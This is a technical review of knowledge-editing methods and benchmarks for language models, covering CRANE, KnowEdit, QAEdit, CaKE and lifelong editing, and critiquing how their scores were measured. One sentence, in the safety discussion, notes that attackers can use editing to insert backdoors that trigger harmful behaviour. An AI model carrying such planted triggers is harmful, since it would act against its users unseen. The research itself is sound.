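Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but under teacher forcing they never write it. To measure what this hides, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, compared teacher-forced accuracy with Grounded Success on 200 test items, using six editing methods. They made single edits to Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and to LLaVA-1.5, which answers directly. An answer counts as a Grounded Success if the model generates it freely, it matches the edit, and another language model judges that the written reasoning relies on the edited fact.

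On Vision-R1, teacher-forced accuracy exceeded Grounded Success by 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the method and the type of picture. On LLaVA-1.5, the gap stayed below 23 points. Teacher forcing doesn't explain the whole gap, since a freely generated answer can be correct and still fail Grounded Success if the reasoning doesn't mention the edit. The study would have been clearer with a third figure showing how often free answers were correct, regardless of the reasoning.

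Huang and colleagues identify three ways in which edits fail:

Editing can cause structural collapse, in which a model loses its usual output format. Vision-R1 normally puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. None of its outputs kept this format after fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, which sends some questions through an edited copy of a layer. GRACE preserved it in 0.5% of outputs, and in-context editing in 85.5%. Even without the format, fine-tuned Vision-R1 had a Grounded Success rate of 68.7% on new photographs compatible with the edit, so the judge must have accepted reasoning outside the required format.

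**Cognitive dissonance** occurs when a model mentions the edited fact in its reasoning but then follows the picture. One edit labelled a photograph of the Central Library at UNAM, a university in Mexico, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Vision-R1's reasoning correctly identified the library and dismissed the edit. With in-context editing, Grounded Success on new photographs fell from 57.2% when the picture was compatible with the edit to 10.8% when it contradicted the edit. For LLaVA-1.5 it fell only from 99.7% to 92.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to models that can reason against an edit, but Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning step, did even worse, at 23.7% and 6.1%.

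It is debatable whether this is a failure. Correcting "ladder" to "barrier" makes the model's answer match the picture, whereas the Brasenose edit requires an answer that contradicts it. The first kind of edit might work well on a model even if the second kind does not.

In **shallow internalization**, the edit works only for the exact question and picture used to make it. The clearest example is GRACE, whose Grounded Success in Qwen2.5-VL was 91.2% on the original question, 0.2% on a rewording and 0.3% on another photograph of the same subject. LoRA stayed above 92% on all three, so the weakness comes from the editing method and not from reasoning models in general.

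Huang and colleagues also use the name CRANE for their proposed remedy. It keeps edited facts in an external store, retrieves one that matches the question or picture, and gives it to a version of Qwen2.5-VL that they trained to use such facts even when the picture contradicts them. Individual edits need no change to the weights. Grounded Success reached 96.9% when the picture contradicted the edit. On unrelated pictures, however, the model kept its answer and reasoning free of irrelevant edits only 68.1% of the time, partly because the system retrieved the wrong fact. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, when the picture contradicted the edit, the model used the edited fact as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time but reached the right final answer only 40.8% of the time.

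## Eight editing methods compared on KnowEdit

The KnowEdit paper, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, is broader than the pitfalls and multimodal studies, which each examined one kind of difficulty. It tests eight editing methods, drawn from all of the paper's three groups of methods, on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, using six datasets.

### Inserting, modifying and erasing

WikiData_recent, the dataset for inserting knowledge, contains facts added to Wikidata after July 2022. Four datasets cover modification. ZsRE contains questions with short factual answers, and WikiData_counterfact pairs questions about popular subjects with false answers. WikiBio uses biographies written by GPT-3, and each edit replaces an inaccurate sentence with the corresponding one from Wikipedia. ConvSent edits are meant to change the model's attitude to a topic, such as bananas. For erasure, Sanitation has 80 test questions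 about information the model should forget, such as John Smith's address. The edited model should answer "I don't know".

KnowEdit's portability score has three parts. The first tests whether the edit holds when the subject is given another name. The second tests reasoning from the edit. If an edit changes the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the model's answer about the First Lady should change too. The third, logical generalization, covers facts that follow directly from the edit, including the same relation in reverse. The main results combine all three, so good scores on aliases can offset poor scores on reasoning.

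### One layer, two training objectives

Two of the eight methods, FT-L and FT-M, are forms of fine-tuning. Both train the same feed-forward layer and differ only in the training objective. For a question $x$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, they minimise:

$$L_{\text{FT-L}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{FT-M}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If the target is "Horacio Coppola" and each name is one token, FT-L trains the model to predict both names immediately after the question. Their probabilities can't total more than 100%, so the best possible result is 50% each, and the objective doesn't indicate which name comes first. FT-M trains the model to predict "Horacio" after the question and "Coppola" after "Horacio", which is much closer to ordinary training. Damien de Mijolla suggested the change, and the group added FT-M to EasyEdit, its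 software package for editing, in March 2024.

### Facts, attitudes and private information

These are the scores for ZsRE and Sanitation, in percent, from the November 2024 revision of the paper:

| Method | ZsRE: edit success | ZsRE: portability | ZsRE: locality | Sanitation: edit success | Sanitation: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.67 | 56.48 | 30.23 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| ICE | 66.01 | 63.94 | 23.14 | 72.50 | 56.58 |
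| AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 100.00 | 58.03 | 75.76 | 2.50 | 65.50 |
| MEND | 96.74 | 60.41 | 92.79 | 0.00 | 5.29 |
| ROME | 96.77 | 52.63 | 53.67 | 85.00 | 50.31 |
| MEMIT | 95.37 | 52.67 | 48.32 | 48.75 | 67.47 |
| FT-L | 53.93 | 45.64 | 73.42 | 0.00 | 14.78 |
| FT-M | 99.98 | 60.31 | 89.78 | 75.00 | 47.07 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that FT-M performs best overall, but the scores support this only loosely. MEND is slightly ahead of it on ZsRE's portability and locality. On WikiData_counterfact, SERAC matches FT-M's edit success and beats it on portability, by 76.07% to 74.36%, and on locality, by 98.96% to 76.76%. FT-M's lead over FT-L is much clearer, so a study that uses FT-L as its only fine-tuning baseline greatly understates how well fine-tuning can work.

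ROME's locality of 53.67% is surprisingly low, given that EasyEdit reports 99.63% in a separate ZsRE comparison on the same model family. The test questions probably account for most of the difference, because KnowEdit's locality tests include other facts about the edited subject, which ROME's edits easily disturb.

Attitudes were harder to edit than facts. The best edit success on ConvSent was SERAC's 62.75%, and most methods scored below 51%.

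Some methods erased information, but they also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. After editing with ROME, the model answered "I don't know" to 85.00% of the questions it should no longer answer, but it kept its original answer to only 50.31% of the others. SERAC preserved all the other answers but erased nothing. Even when the model answers "I don't know", the information may not be gone, since the model may still output it in response to a different question.

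The paper's prose still gives ROME's erasure scores as 90% and 55.61%. It also says FT-L has better portability than ROME, but the revised table shows the opposite on all three fact datasets. EasyEdit's notes attribute the revision to improvements to AdaLoRA and bug fixes for ROME and MEMIT. They call the new results better, although both of ROME's erasure scores are lower in the revised table than in the prose.

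Zhang and colleagues also see editing as a possible way to reduce toxic language, social bias and leaks of private information, because it changes few weights and needs less labelled data than conventional safety training. They cite methods that remove harmful words from feed-forward layers, weaken associations between gender and profession, or switch off neurons linked to private data. They admit that most edits against toxicity target individual words, so a model that can't write "bombs" also can't warn against making them. Benchmarks may miss biases that depend on context, and bias in the training data remains a deeper problem. They add that researchers still need ways to verify that private information is gone, and that attackers can use editing to insert backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behaviour.

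### From five edits to a thousand

The claim that editing does little harm to a model's general ability is based on a test of five edits. Zhang and colleagues made these edits in sequence with each of five methods, then ran six benchmarks. Most scores barely changed, but FT-L's score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 45.39% to 34.60%.

The scoring of MMLU, one of the six benchmarks, also appears to be faulty. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but the unedited model scored 6.87%. The software may have failed to recognise most of the model's answers. The score of 7.43% after editing with ROME is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model lost any knowledge.

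In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues mixed facts from three datasets and made up to 1,000 edits in sequence with FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA. AdaLoRA stayed fairly stable for about the first 100 edits, but by 1,000 all three methods had dropped sharply on every measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods keep changing the same layers whatever the fact, and because each method's calculations are designed for the original model, which earlier edits have already altered.

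Editing can seriously damage a model well before 1,000 edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reasoning benchmarks after 10 and 100 edits. ROME reduced average accuracy by 2.74 points after 10 edits and to nearly zero after 100. AlphaEdit, which restricts changes to directions that should not affect existing facts, caused little loss even after 100. The claim of little harm may therefore hold for a handful of edits, but beyond that it depends heavily on the method.

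### What causal tracing locates

ROME chooses which layer to edit by causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure that Meng and colleagues used on facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Zhang and colleagues tried it on three questions about the Japanese pop group SMAP: which country it was formed in, what that country's language is, and what type of group it was. Causal tracing pointed to roughly the same place for all three. If it located whole facts, the first two questions should have shared more layers with each other than with the third. There was also little difference between related and unrelated facts in a comparison on two larger datasets.

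"A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models" concludes that causal tracing seems to locate the entity rather than the whole fact. This makes sense because the procedure adds noise only to the subject's name, so it mainly reveals where the model recovers information about that subject. It doesn't show how the model later uses that information, which portability depends on.

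Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied that later stage in *CaKE*. Suppose an edit makes Eddie Mathews a citizen of the United Kingdom, and the model must then answer a question about the capital of his country of citizenship. In their account, the model's early layers work out the country, the middle layers carry it to the last token of the question, and later layers find the capital there.

They tested this account by replacing the country's representation at the last token with that of another country. In Llama-3-8B, the answer changed to match in 85.35% of cases. They also looked at questions the model got wrong despite knowing both facts. When it failed the second step in every context, they detected the intermediate answer at the last token in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 67.8% when the model answered correctly.

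This account explains why editing one part of the model is often not enough. ROME edits early layers, so if the second step needs the edited fact, the model may identify the relevant entity only after those layers have run. WISE edits a late layer, so if the first step needs the edited fact, the model has already completed that step with the old fact by the time it reaches the edited layer.

CaKE trains small LoRA matrices in every layer on examples that require the new fact at different stages. If the new fact is that PersonX has become a citizen of Japan, one example has three people in different-coloured clothes, with PersonX in green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions PersonX's country.

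On MQuAKE-CF, a set of multi-step questions, Llama-3-8B answered 57.3% correctly after editing with CaKE and 17.6% after ROME, even though the ROME-edited model got 86.8% of the individual steps right. LoRA trained on plain statements of the facts scored 27.6%. Because CaKE also uses LoRA, much of its gain presumably comes from the training examples. The advantage was smaller on Llama-3-70B, where CaKE scored 65.4% and plain LoRA 53.2%. General ability changed little, with MMLU falling from 63.83% before editing to 62.98% after. But Yao and colleagues tested only direct answers, without written reasoning, and leave reversed facts for future work.

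### Edited models in ordinary question answering

Yang and colleagues tested whether edits work in ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and scored each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. They put instructions before each question, let the model generate its answer freely and stop on its own, and used another language model to judge the result.

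Across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. GRACE at 1.2% and WISE at 21.6% pull that average down, and the other four methods average 52.0%. These are the reliability scores for FT-M and a corrected version of ROME, in percent:

| Model and dataset | FT-M: usual test | FT-M: realistic test | ROME: usual test | ROME: realistic test |
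|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, ZsRE | 100.0 | 56.2 | 96.4 | 74.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, QAEdit | 100.0 | 61.1 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3-8b, ZsRE | 100.0 | 70.6 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3-8b, QAEdit | 100.0 | 56.0 | 98.7 | 69.1 |

On the model KnowEdit used, ROME beats FT-M on ZsRE in the realistic test, reversing their earlier order. FT-M stays narrowly ahead on QAEdit with that model, but not with Llama-3-8b. KnowEdit's ranking therefore depends partly on how the tester collects answers.

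Cutting answers to the target's length inflated scores more than teacher forcing did. With instructions before the question, replacing teacher forcing with free generation lowered FT-M's score on Llama-3-8b from 93.7% to 80.0%. When a language model judged the answers, letting the edited model continue until it stopped naturally lowered the score from 75.1% to 52.8% with instructions, and from 100% to 20.2% without them. An answer can still be useful despite the extra text. One edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which is poor output but would still tell a user who won the first Nobel Prize in physics.

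After 1,000 sequential edits on QAEdit, average success across three models was about 9%, and it would have been under 3% without FT-M. FT-M still gave the new answer to 53.1% of questions on Llama-2-7b-chat, 45.4% on Mistral-7b and 22.9% on Llama-3-8b. But its locality scores were only 7.2%, 20.4% and 0.4%, so it also changed many unrelated answers.

### How KnowEdit collected its answers

Zhang and colleagues report using free generation, but they ran all their experiments with EasyEdit, whose "original" evaluation was token-level teacher forcing, according to the package's March 2025 notes. EasyEdit added Yang and colleagues' more realistic test that month. The notes don't specify which evaluation produced KnowEdit's scores.

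KnowEdit's scores suggest that it used teacher forcing. On ZsRE with the same model, Yang and colleagues obtained teacher-forced reliability of 100.0% for FT-M, 96.7% for MEND, 96.4% for ROME and 95.0% for MEMIT. KnowEdit reports edit success of 99.98%, 96.74%, 96.77% and 95.37%, respectively. The match isn't proof, because the test sets differ and free generation can give similar scores if the tester cuts answers to the target's length and adds no instructions. Either way, KnowEdit's scores probably overstate how often an edited model would answer correctly in normal use.

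### Locality and lifelong editing in 2026

KnowEdit's locality measure is more reliable than its edit success measure because it doesn't depend on reference answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* found that the reference answer matched Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer before editing on only about 33% of 2,000 ZsRE locality questions. On the rest, 37.6% of tokens still counted as correct under teacher forcing.

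Such scores are a poor basis for comparing methods. When the researchers ranked ten methods on two datasets, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for one reference-based measure and −0.09 for another, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They propose instead comparing the model's most likely next tokens before and after the edit. When they compared only the top token, the correlation was 0.97. KnowEdit also compares the model before and after the edit, but it counts each answer only as changed or unchanged.

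Work on lifelong editing, in which edits keep arriving, confirms that older methods fail quickly. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found that FT-L, MEMIT and a corrected ROME had nearly stopped working on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a full sequence of edits from a revised MQuAKE. AlphaEdit did much better, but its reliability fell from 91.2% under teacher forcing to 60.4% in free generation.

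Their own method, GLIME, trains on each new fact, on earlier edits again, and on general examples of better and worse responses. It also keeps each update away from directions that earlier edits used. GLIME reached 83.0% reliability in free generation and remained fairly stable through 5,000 edits on ZsRE, whereas AlphaEdit dropped sharply after about 3,000. Portability was still weak. GLIME scored 18.4% on questions that needed several steps, compared with 7.9% for AlphaEdit.

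Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why small changes to the weights can do so much damage. A layer's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the hidden state by $c_k$ along direction $k$, its relative size is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled inputs and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the hidden state in that direction before the edit. When $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small shift is large by comparison, and further edits can add to it. The formula alone doesn't show that these directions matter to the model's answers. Larger relative shifts did go with lower reliability for ROME, MEMIT and WISE, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

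In their experiments, SCR, which retrieves stored text and leaves the weights unchanged, beat every method that changes or adds parameters. On a reasoning model after sequential edits from ZsRE, SCR had 90.00% reliability and 45.26% portability, compared with 46.00% and 7.62% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's locality was 8.00%, but the unedited model scored only 15.50% on the same questions. Both this comparison and the one by Jung and colleagues tested FT-L but not FT-M, which kept the most edits in the QAEdit test. SCR answers more slowly than an edited model because it must search its stored text and read a longer input for each question.
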